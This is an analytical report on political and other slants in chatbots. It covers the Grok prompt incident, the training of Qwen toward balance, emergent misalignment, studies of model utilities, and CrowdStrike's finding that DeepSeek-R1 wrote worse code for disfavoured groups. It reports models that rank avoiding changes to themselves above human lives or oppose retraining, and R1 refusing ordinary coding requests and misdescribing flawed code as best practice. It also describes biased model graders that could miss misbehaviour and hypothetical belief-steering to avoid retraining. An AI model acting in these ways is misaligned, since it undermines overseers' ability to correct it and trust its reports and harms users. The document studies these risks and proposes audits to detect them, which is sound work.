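The company gave a fuller explanation on July 11, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to other code had mistakenly added old instructions to Grok's prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. After removing parts of the instructions and retesting Grok to find the harmful ones, xAI's engineers blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply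 like a human and keep the post engaging. Together, according to xAI, these led Grok to copy the hate speech in a thread when it should have refused to answer.

This explanation is plausible for the worst posts, which appeared during those 16 hours, but it doesn't account for everything. Axios reports that on July 5, two days before the faulty update, Grok had already repeated the antisemitic trope that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios. That was after Musk's announcement, so the public prompt may have contributed, but a single answer isn't enough to show whether it did.

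xAI's word "deprecated" also needs care. It means that the instructions were out of date, so somebody at xAI had presumably once written them on purpose. The full statement, which *Groks instructies* reproduces, shows that they also told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Their return on July 7 may have been an accident, but their content was close to what Musk had been asking for in public. The Nazi posts were therefore probably an unintended result of instructions that somebody did intend. There is no sign that xAI wanted praise for Hitler, which embarrassed the company and forced it to take its product offline.

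Musk owned the company behind Grok and, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, blamed mainstream training data for Grok's disagreements with him. That diagnosis was reasonable, since training data are a likely source of slant, so the case isn't strictly an example of harm from a false accusation. But the public remedy was a set of broad instructions about whom to distrust and what not to be afraid of saying, which a model can apply to almost any subject.

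The New York Times tested successive versions of Grok on 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, The Decoder reports. According to FlowingData, by July 11 Grok's answers had moved right mainly on the government and the economy, while those that had moved left were mostly about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Musk's complaint that Grok was too "woke" was largely about social issues, so xAI seems to have worsened the slant he disliked on some of those issues.

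xAI says that it normally tests Grok's system prompt on many kinds of X user before a release. Either those tests didn't cover the update of July 7 or they missed the problem, and the company has since added more checks. It didn't abandon the idea behind the prompt. The revised version still encouraged politically incorrect claims, provided that Grok had "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". xAI evidently thought that the instruction to match other people's tone had done most of the damage.

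### Training a slant away

Phan and colleagues, who also measured slant, tried a more careful correction by training Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, to treat the two political sides alike. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the training needed only about 1,000 prompts.

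Half of the prompts trained the model's tone. For each topic, the researchers had a model write one left-leaning and one right-leaning sample answer. The judge placed Qwen's answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and an answer at 3 earned the most. The judge also scored how helpful the answer was, and the researchers multiplied the two:

reward = balance × helpfulness

Because the two scores are multiplied, a perfectly balanced answer that gives the user nothing gets no reward. If they were added, the model could get part of the reward by politely refusing everyone. On the other half of the prompts, the model was rewarded only for helpfulness. Training on those prompts alone would have taught it to argue whatever the user wanted, with no limit on spin.

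Qwen's score for balanced tone rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 did the final grading, so the gains did not come only from Qwen learning to score well with the grader used in training. On Anthropic's public test, Qwen rose from 82% to 98%. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 a system prompt about even-handedness, its tone improved but its helpfulness fell. Training therefore seems to work better than instructions, at least for this model.

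The result depends on where the researchers set the midpoint. If the right-leaning sample answers were more extreme than the left-leaning ones, an answer scored 3 would lean right, and the model would learn to treat that slant as neutral. Phan and colleagues checked for this when they chose a model to write the samples, but no human has written or labelled any of them. They also tested only single answers, so a slant that emerges over a long conversation could remain.

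#### Whether the cause remains

A more basic worry is that this kind of training removes the visible slant but leaves its cause in place, because the judge evaluates only the answers. A model could learn to write evenly about politics while whatever made it lean still influences its behaviour elsewhere, and the developer would no longer see the slant that might have led them to investigate.

The cause does remain in one literal sense. Phan and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Without the additional weights, the old slant comes back. But the model uses both sets whenever it answers, so this doesn't settle whether the combined model still has the old disposition.

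The best evidence against the worry comes from a test on a different subject. Phan and colleagues had Qwen choose between outcomes that affected different numbers of people from different groups. From its choices they calculated an exchange rate, for example how many Black lives the model treated as equivalent to a given number of white lives. A rate of 1 means equal value. They report the average distance from equality on a logarithmic scale, and raising 10 to that number turns it into a typical ratio. For race, the distance fell from 1.58 to 0.52:

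10^1.58 ≈ 38 before training, 10^0.52 ≈ 3.3 after

| Groups compared | Compared with | Typical ratio before | Typical ratio after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Races | White people | 38 | 3.3 |
| Political orientations | Moderates | 28 | 4.8 |
| Religions | Atheists | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Public figures | The model itself | 35 | 15 |

Before training, Qwen valued every other racial group well below white people. On a scale of policy preferences where Joe Biden scores −9.4 and Donald Trump +9.7, it scored −8.1, so a left–right test would have classed it as liberal and missed what is arguably a much worse bias. After training it scored −5.0, still on the Democratic side.

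The reward had nothing to do with the value of lives, so the training changed more than the tone of political essays, and Qwen probably did not just memorise how to discuss a list of topics. This is weaker evidence that the cause of the slant is gone, because the exchange rates are also calculated from Qwen's answers. Qwen may have learned a general rule to treat matched groups alike whenever somebody asks about them. That rule would improve every score in the experiment but might not affect, for example, how the model ranks job applicants when nobody mentions race.

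If a slant is a by-product of training data, users mostly need a rule that reliably produces balanced answers, and the developer can repeat the training with the next model. If the slant comes from an aim of the model's own, balanced answers in a test are less reassuring, because the aim might still affect what the model does elsewhere. Developers could check for this by training the corrected model on unrelated tasks and seeing whether the slant returns, or by looking for the slant in work where the model has no obvious cue to be balanced.

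### False alarms

Repeated mistaken accusations might also make people ignore a correct one. The closest evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

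JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) reached a different result in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which draws on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The share of false alarms in a county didn't predict whether its residents took shelter, and residents had little idea what that share was. Simmons and Sutter used deaths, which are stronger evidence than people's reports of their own behaviour, but regions with many false alarms may also differ in ways they could not measure. False alarms may well weaken the response to later warnings, but this is not certain even for tornadoes.

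Tornado warnings are only loosely comparable to accusations of chatbot bias. People soon find out whether a tornado came, but they usually never find out whether a company biased its chatbot on purpose, so they have little chance to learn that an accuser is unreliable. Tornado warnings also come from a single weather service, whereas the accusations come from politicians, journalists and researchers with very different records. People might stop listening to the other party's politicians but not to other accusers.

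False accusations of manipulation could do more harm than false tornado warnings in one way. A chatbot's slant is often real even when the claim that it was intentional is wrong, whereas a false tornado warning normally means there is no tornado. A company that disproves the claim about its motives may leave people thinking that it has disproved the slant as well. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens.

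Developers hear the accusations too, and they might start to treat every report of slant as politically motivated. Anthropic's behaviour suggests that this isn't inevitable. Roytburg reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained of "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about the company. Anthropic still published a test on which two competitors scored higher than Claude.

### The hostile media effect

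Some false alarms come from the way partisans perceive bias. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers the same American television reports about the 1982 massacre in Beirut. Each group thought the reports were biased against its own side and would turn neutral viewers against it. Each also recalled more negative references to its own side than positive ones. Viewers who knew more about the crisis perceived more bias.

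The effect is a good reason to distrust a lone complaint from a committed partisan. A conservative may sincerely see a liberal slant in a balanced answer about abortion, and a liberal may see a conservative one. But the effect can't fully explain why people perceive slant in chatbots, because in the study Harrison describes, Democrats also perceived a slant to the left. It may still have made Republicans overestimate that slant.

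Complaints about chatbots are also harder to judge than complaints about television, because two users who disagree may have received different answers. Vallone and colleagues could be sure that both groups had watched the same reports. In July 2025, users accused Grok of a conservative bias. Fortune reports that one user had recently received an answer that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", which cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Since xAI's changes moved some answers right and others left, both the users' complaint and Musk's could have been accurate.

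An investigator who receives such complaints should therefore ask for the exact prompts and answers, then show the answers to people from both parties without saying who complained. If people whom the slant would favour also notice it, the hostile media effect is unlikely to explain the complaints.

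## What is missed when slant is dismissed as an accident

Even when people from both parties agree that a chatbot's answers lean, an investigator may blame the training data and end the investigation. Training data is usually the best guess, but an investigator who blames it out of habit will also do so when the slant comes from an aim of the model's own.

### The early-warning argument

The case for treating slant as a possible early sign of misalignment has four steps:

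1. A model with aims of its own could gain from changing what people believe.
2. Its first attempts could look like ordinary bias.
3. If people routinely dismiss such bias as an accident, they lose the occasion to check for an aim.
4. Correcting the model later costs more than correcting it now.

A model might gain from changing people's beliefs because people decide whether to retrain, restrict or replace it. Betley and colleagues warn that models with pro-AI values could influence human attitudes in ways that reduce safety. All copies of a model have the same dispositions, and Finke and Casper point out that an AI's biases repeat identically "across hundreds of millions of instances". A mere tendency to speak well of AI could therefore have the effect of a campaign without any coordination between conversations, even though one slanted answer gains the model almost nothing. However, a tendency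 that involves no planning is very hard to distinguish from a by-product of training.

Early steering could pass for ordinary bias because a slightly warmer adjective attracts less attention than a lie. Critics can fairly object that a slant by itself is then no evidence of steering, and that anyone who treats it as a warning could suspect every model forever. But the suspicion could be tested, because steering should vary with what the model stands to gain. A slant on taxes that comes from web text should stay the same when the user mentions that the model is about to be retrained.

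Developers test for misalignment without waiting for complaints about politics, but their usual tests can miss this kind of problem, so dismissing slant may leave misaligned aims undetected. Anthropic rates Claude models as honest overall, with some exceptions, in its recent model cards, yet Betley and colleagues found dishonest answers from the same models in most of their experiments. The bias appeared only when they compared answers to different versions of a question. Nearly every chatbot has some slant, however, and investigating each one fully would leave no time for better leads. It therefore makes sense to check quickly whether the slant changes with the stakes, and to investigate fully only if it does.

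The claim that delay makes slant more difficult to correct is the hardest to defend for current models. Phan and colleagues evened out a small model's political answers with about 1,000 prompts, and companies replace their models often. But slants can spread from one model to another. When the security firm CrowdStrike tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, it found that a smaller model trained on R1's answers often had stronger biases than R1. Correction would also become harder if a model could recognise tests and behave well only in them, because its developers would see no sign that the correction had failed.

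### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on emergent misalignment give reason to doubt that a slant is confined to the subject where people noticed it. People who call a slant accidental often assume that it is. In 2025 Jan Betley and other researchers fine-tuned several models, training them further on a narrow set of examples. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the assistant in these examples supplied code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

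Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The second result suggests that flawed code alone wasn't the cause. The models seem to have learned something about what kind of assistant would slip such code to a user who hadn't asked for it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, provides evidence for this from models' internal activity. The researchers compared that activity before and after fine-tuning and identified several "misaligned persona" features, patterns of activity that correspond to a type of character. One of these, a toxic persona, controlled emergent misalignment most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would become misaligned. The researchers also produced the effect with reinforcement learning and in models without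 safety training.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of persona features in four open models. Manipulating single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text related to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Like the political phrases a model picks up from the web, these stories were not written to corrupt a chatbot.

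The size of the effect remains unclear. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judge models and cut-offs, and the rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on odd but harmless material, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic tastes, as did 4.52% after training on toilet humour and similar themes. Some of what researchers measure may therefore be a general weakening of safety training that involves no villainous character. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, training on insecure code produces the effect only in versions specialised for programming.

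It is also unclear how easily developers can reverse it. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and the safe advice seemed to restore good behaviour after only 40 examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. This result is a reason for caution about both quick fixes and dramatic findings of misalignment.

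These experiments show that narrow training can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of that training, without anyone planning it. None of them began with a political slant, so they don't show that a left-leaning chatbot has a bad character hidden inside it.

### Consistent preferences and the value of lives

Fine-tuning on bad examples is an artificial way to get a badly behaved model. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for unintended values in models without such training. They used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each comparison with the order reversed, which gave them a probability for each choice.

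The researchers then gave every outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model tends to choose it. Each utility has a mean μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A model that answered haphazardly would not fit any set of utilities well. Larger models fitted better, and the largest ones almost never chose in circles (A over B, B over C, but C over A). Such cycles had a probability below 1%.

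Some of these consistent choices were disturbing. GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their values had changed. More reassuringly, most of the larger models strongly disfavoured outcomes that gave an AI power through physical force.

The exchange rates need care. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each group, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. If two groups have the same a, the exchange rate between them is

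N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁) / a)

As an invented example, suppose the gap between b₂ and b₁ is 0.46. If a = 1, about 1.6 lives in one group equal one in the other. If a = 0.2, the same gap produces a ratio of about 10. A shocking ratio can therefore come from mild favouritism in a model that barely responds to how many people live or die. That would also be a serious fault, but a different one from despising Americans.

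Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models from different companies have similar utilities, and they suspect overlapping training data is the cause. The values could well be by-products of training. The researchers still object to treating them as a collection of random biases, because the models' choices are consistent with each other and, in some tests, predicted what a model would pick in a free-form answer. For the largest models, the free-form answer matched the highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

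#### Whether the preferences matter outside the test

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the forced choices with seven models and again found consistent preferences. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

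Judges who didn't know which outcome each piece of work was for chose the work done for the model's preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could notice real differences, since they chose work written under an instruction to try hard in 76.8% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the preferences a model shows when choosing between "A" and "B" need not motivate it in other tasks.

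The experiment tested the quality of writing, though, and slant concerns its content. In experiments by Betley and colleagues, a preference for a good cause did change the content of an estimate. In an exploratory test, they also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when the models favoured the recipient. The two sets of results may differ because models care more about a charity or a recipient than about most outcomes they rank, but nobody has established this.

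A model's preferences can also depend on its task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices, either with no task or while the models were supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another.

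The most alarming claims concern human life and self-preservation, which were among the least stable subjects. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts. A model whose ranking depends this much on what it is writing is unlikely to be carrying out a plan.

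### DeepSeek's insecure code

Almost everything said so far about unintended values comes from experiments that no customer would encounter. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) describes a more practical problem, in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

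CrowdStrike prepared 50 programming tasks and told the model whom the code was for, using 121 combinations of descriptions. These included a financial institution in Tibet and organisations run by Uyghurs, the banned religious movement Falun Gong, or the Islamic State. The company sent each request five times, for a total of 30,250 answers per model. It used another model to rate the code's security, and those ratings matched a human reviewer's on whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled cases.

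When the prompt didn't describe the client, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share was 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. In one example for a Tibetan financial institution, R1 wrote secret values directly into the program, handled users' data unsafely and produced invalid code. Its answer still described the code as following PayPal's best practices. R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, while Western models almost always fulfilled such requests.

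The Tibetan control system alone is weak evidence. Fifty tasks, each sent five times, give 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. If the answers are independent and the normal rate also comes from 250 answers, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors. Chance produces a gap at least that large in about 3% of comparisons, so a few of the 121 combinations should show one even if the descriptions had no effect. CrowdStrike's broader finding that code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet is more persuasive, and the refusals are too frequent to be chance.

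#### Possible causes

Deliberate sabotage is a fairly poor explanation. A saboteur would want working code with a hidden flaw, but the Tibetan example didn't run. CrowdStrike also considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code.

The refusals are different, because DeepSeek may well have trained R1 to avoid Falun Gong. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". CrowdStrike tested the model itself, without the filters of DeepSeek's app, so the refusals must come from training. R1's reasoning sometimes described the group as sensitive but still included a detailed plan for the code, and R1 then answered only that it couldn't assist.

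CrowdStrike suggests that the insecure code could be emergent misalignment. Training R1 to follow the party's line may have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad, and that association may then have affected its code. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment supports a simpler version of this idea. When success in the competition would fund something harmful, models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for which no outcome was mentioned. R1 may similarly put less effort into work for clients it has learned to avoid. In that case, the insecure code would be an unintended effect of deliberately training R1 to censor.

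A more mundane explanation is that training documents that mention Tibet contain worse code, or that mentioning any unusual client makes the model's code worse. If the judge saw who the client was, its own associations could also have affected its assessment. The least supported explanation is that R1 has an aim of its own, because it is hard to see how a broken payment system in Tibet would serve one.

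A few further tests could separate these explanations:

- Give the same tasks to the base model from which DeepSeek built R1. If the gap is already there, the training text is the likely cause, and if not, post-training is.
- Add clients from remote places without political significance, and compare them with groups that nearly all developers train their models to avoid.
- Remove every mention of the client before judging the code.
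- Check whether the flaws are ordinary carelessness or form a pattern that an attacker could use.
- Look inside the model for the persona features that appear in emergent misalignment, and see whether naming a sensitive group activates them.

Only DeepSeek's own records could settle what the company intended, but some commentators drew conclusions without them. The title of Uren (2025), *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suggests obedience, which fits the refusals better than the bad code. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry about CrowdStrike's earlier results, is more useful because it classified the case as an incident based on the harm that flawed or withheld code can cause, whatever the motive. In another CrowdStrike test, for example, R1 built a website for a Uyghur organisation with an administration panel that anyone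 could open.

### The sceptical case

The tendency to see intentions everywhere has misled scientists before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and many people took this as a new phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded everything that another chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that Nim's longest "sentence" was a jumbled demand for an orange, and that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

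Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, think studies of scheming repeat these mistakes by relying on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions and a clear theory, and describing models in language that assumes beliefs and desires. In one of their examples, a model is told both to finish a task and to shut down. If it wavers, researchers may report that it resists shutdown. But a model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better might waver in the same way, and nobody would consider that dangerous. Gupta and colleagues note that a later investigation traced much of one reported case of shutdown resistance to unclear instructions.

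This criticism also applies to slant. A lopsided pair of answers is an anecdote, and anyone who says "the model wants to protect its maker" is assuming what a study should test. But Summerfield and colleagues don't recommend dismissing the risk of scheming. They say current methods are too weak for strong claims "either way". They also say scheming is possible in principle, because developers often train models on vaguely specified goals and the training text is full of people who deceive others to gain power.

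Another reason for doubt is that models often fail without any pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error into bias, which is consistent slant, and variance, which is random noise. They measure incoherence as variance's share of the total, so if squared bias is 0.04 and variance is 0.12, incoherence is 0.12 / 0.16, or 75%. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on science questions, programming and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but often not on hard ones. The researchers therefore expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of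 a wrong goal.

If they are right, a model is less likely to carry out a long and complicated plan to change public opinion. But their result has little bearing on slant, which belongs to the bias term. They also measured errors mostly on tasks with correct answers, where they believe the training goals were well specified. They warn that consistent error could dominate as models improve if the goals are poorly specified, and "be fair about politics" is a very poorly specified goal.

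### Which slants would be better evidence

A left–right slant is weak evidence of misalignment because training text, human ratings and safety rules would produce one anyway. A model with aims of its own would also have no obvious reason to care about abortion or the death penalty. Slants about AI itself are more informative, especially where the model's interests differ from the company's.

| Direction of the slant | As a by-product | As the company's design | As the model's own aim |
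| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left or right in party politics | Expected | Plausible if the owner has political goals | No clear reason |
| In favour of AI in general | Expected if the training text praises AI | Plausible, since it helps sales | Plausible |
| In favour of the developer | Plausible | Expected | Plausible |
| In favour of the model itself or related models | Plausible | Plausible | Expected |
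| Against monitoring, retraining or shutting down the model | Plausible, for example from science fiction | Unlikely if the company relies on these controls | Expected |

A model that argues against its own company's control would be the strongest evidence, since a company has little reason to want such a model. An investigator would still have to rule out that the model was imitating stories about rebellious machines.

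#### Slants about AI and its risks

Researchers have measured several of these slants, with mixed results. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in most recommendation lists, usually in first place. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%. Years of excited writing about AI would explain this well. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found no uniform preference for machines over people.

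Models also don't generally play down the dangers of AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a survey question about this risk. Almost all named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. A model that was trying to make people relax about oversight would probably answer differently. This is only mildly reassuring, because the answers probably reflect published expert polls and developers' training choices. A model that repeats a well-known figure can still give biased answers about a particular law.

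#### Slants about the developer and related models

Chatbots' favouritism towards their developers is better documented. xAI's models scored 0.15 on Finke and Casper's scale, where 1 would mean that a company's models always discuss its own scandals favourably and other companies' scandals unfavourably. In one conversation, a user gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model said no and brought up lawsuits against OpenAI. Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favourable, so it isn't typical, but it shows how favouritism towards a developer can affect a model's answers about regulating that developer.

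In at least one case, the slant seems to come from outside the underlying model. *Relative Bias* (2025) compared Meta's chatbot with Llama 4, the open model it is built on, on ten sensitive questions about the company. The chatbot's answers differed clearly from those of other models, but Llama 4's did not. The slant is therefore better explained by something Meta added for the chatbot, such as instructions or extra training, than by an aim in Llama 4 itself.

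Betley and colleagues tested whether coding agents (models that do programming work) favour related models by asking them to grade answers in a file. A single model had written all the answers, but labels attributed them to different models. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse in one of two sets of answers. A general belief that one of the two labelled models is better can't explain these opposite results. The agents mostly gave no sign of using the labels. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

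A model's bias towards related models matters more for safety than most political slants, because companies use models to evaluate and monitor other models. A grader with this bias could miss the misbehaviour it is supposed to catch, even if the bias is unintentional.

#### Whether any deployed model slants answers for its own ends

Nobody appears to have shown that a model slants its answers to gain something. The grading test and the earlier question about the AI bubble come closest, because the answers changed when only the company or model involved changed. But a model that had simply learned a favorable bias toward Anthropic in training would give the same answers, without trying to gain anything. Betley and colleagues describe many of the biases as small, and they ran no tests in high-stakes real work. They also developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the comparison may make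 Claude look worse than it is.

In a more direct test, researchers would ask chatbots for advice on a bill about AI oversight. One version of the bill would lead to retraining the chatbot itself, another to retraining a competitor's model, and a third to neither. If the advice became more hostile to the bill only when the chatbot itself was affected, a general dislike of regulation could not explain the change. The researchers could then have the user disagree and see whether the chatbot tried other ways to change the user's mind.

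## How to weigh the two errors and act before the cause is known

A company or regulator may have to respond to a slant before anyone has run such tests. How sure they need to be of its cause depends on what they plan to do. An audit that finds nothing wastes some staff time, whereas a false public accusation can hurt a company for years and is hard to take back. Doctors make similar choices. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that they may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it is lethal and needs quick action, but want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

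### The decision threshold

Suppose an investigator suspects a particular cause, and p is the probability that the suspicion is right. Acting on a wrong suspicion costs C_false_alarm. Failing to act on a correct one costs C_miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting costs (1 − p) × C_false_alarm on average, and not acting costs p × C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false_alarm

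Solving for p gives the decision threshold:

p > C_false_alarm / (C_false_alarm + C_miss)

The unit doesn't matter, because the result depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives the same rule for courts. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90%. If both errors are equally bad, as they may be in a civil dispute, the threshold is 50%.

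C_false_alarm and C_miss depend on the action as well as on the suspicion. For an audit, C_false_alarm is mainly the auditors' time, and C_miss is the damage the model goes on to do. For a public accusation, C_false_alarm includes the harm to innocent people's reputations and the risk that the public will dismiss a real slant along with the false charge. C_miss is the extra damage from staying silent, which may be small if an audit is already under way.

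### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An investigator thinks one chatbot in 100 engages in goal-directed steering, so the prior probability is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. For each new observation, the investigator multiplies the odds by that observation's likelihood ratio.

The investigator finds that a chatbot has an ordinary political slant. Suppose 96% of steering chatbots have one, and so do 80% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 96/80 = 1.2, and the probability of steering barely changes:

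1.2 / (1.2 + 99) ≈ 1.2%

Now suppose the chatbot's advice on a bill about AI oversight becomes more hostile only when the bill would lead to its own retraining. If 40% of steering chatbots would show this pattern and only 2% of others, the likelihood ratio is 20:

20 / (20 + 99) ≈ 17%

For an audit, the investigator gives a false alarm a weight of 1 and a miss a weight of 19, so the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. For a public accusation, a false alarm has a weight of 80 and a miss has a weight of 20, so the threshold is 80%.

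| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Probability of steering | Audit (above 5%) | Accusation (above 80%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary political slant | 1.2 | 1.2% | No | No |
| Hostility that depends on the model's own stake | 20 | 17% | Yes | No |

At 17%, about five in six audits would be of models that aren't steering anyone. That is normal with a low threshold and doesn't mean the auditors have failed.

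Nobody knows the true prior, but with these ratios and costs, the decisions in the table stay the same for any prior between about 0.3% and 4.2%. Above that range, even an ordinary political slant would justify an audit, and below it, the more telling pattern would not justify one.

A second observation with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise the probability to just over 80%, but only if it were independent of the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cameras pointed at the same spot. If an innocent person who looks like the suspect walks past, both cameras record the same misleading image, so the second recording adds almost nothing. Asking the chatbot about the same bill in different words is like adding a second camera. A company record showing that engineers had noticed the bias and ruled out more mundane causes would be closer to independent evidence.

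The 17% also covers only the possibility that the model has an aim of its own. An investigator who suspects the company needs a different prior and different likelihood ratios, because each ratio compares two explanations. Grok's unprompted replies about "white genocide" were strong evidence that somebody had given it an instruction, but they were about equally likely whether that person was an employee or the owner, so the ratio between those two explanations was about 1.

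### Limits of the formula

Correct decisions aren't really free, since an audit takes staff time even when it finds something. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, describe the medical version of the formula, which Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced in the 1970s. It deals with this by using net figures:

threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

B is how much better off a sick patient is with the treatment than without it, and H is how much worse off a healthy patient is. In the chatbot example, suppose undetected steering does 20 points of damage and an audit does 1, whatever it finds. The net benefit of auditing a steering model is then 19 points, and the threshold is still 5%.

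Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting. The formula assumes that the probability of a disease is independent of the value of the outcomes, which is false if doctors define the disease by the outcome they want to prevent. An investigator who defined manipulation as "slant that does harm" would make the same mistake, because the harm would count once in the probability and again in the estimated damage. The investigator should instead estimate the probability of a cause separately from the damage it would do.

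Some philosophers object that a high probability isn't enough to convict anyone. If 85% of the chatbots that flatter their owners did so on the owner's orders, any company with such a chatbot would be over the 80% threshold before anyone had looked at what that company did. Alex Stein, one of the critics discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires that the evidence survive "individualized scrutiny". This is a good reason to demand evidence about the particular company, such as an instruction or an internal message, before accusing it. An audit can begin without such evidence, because its purpose is to look for it.

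### When costs are uneven, disputed or catastrophic

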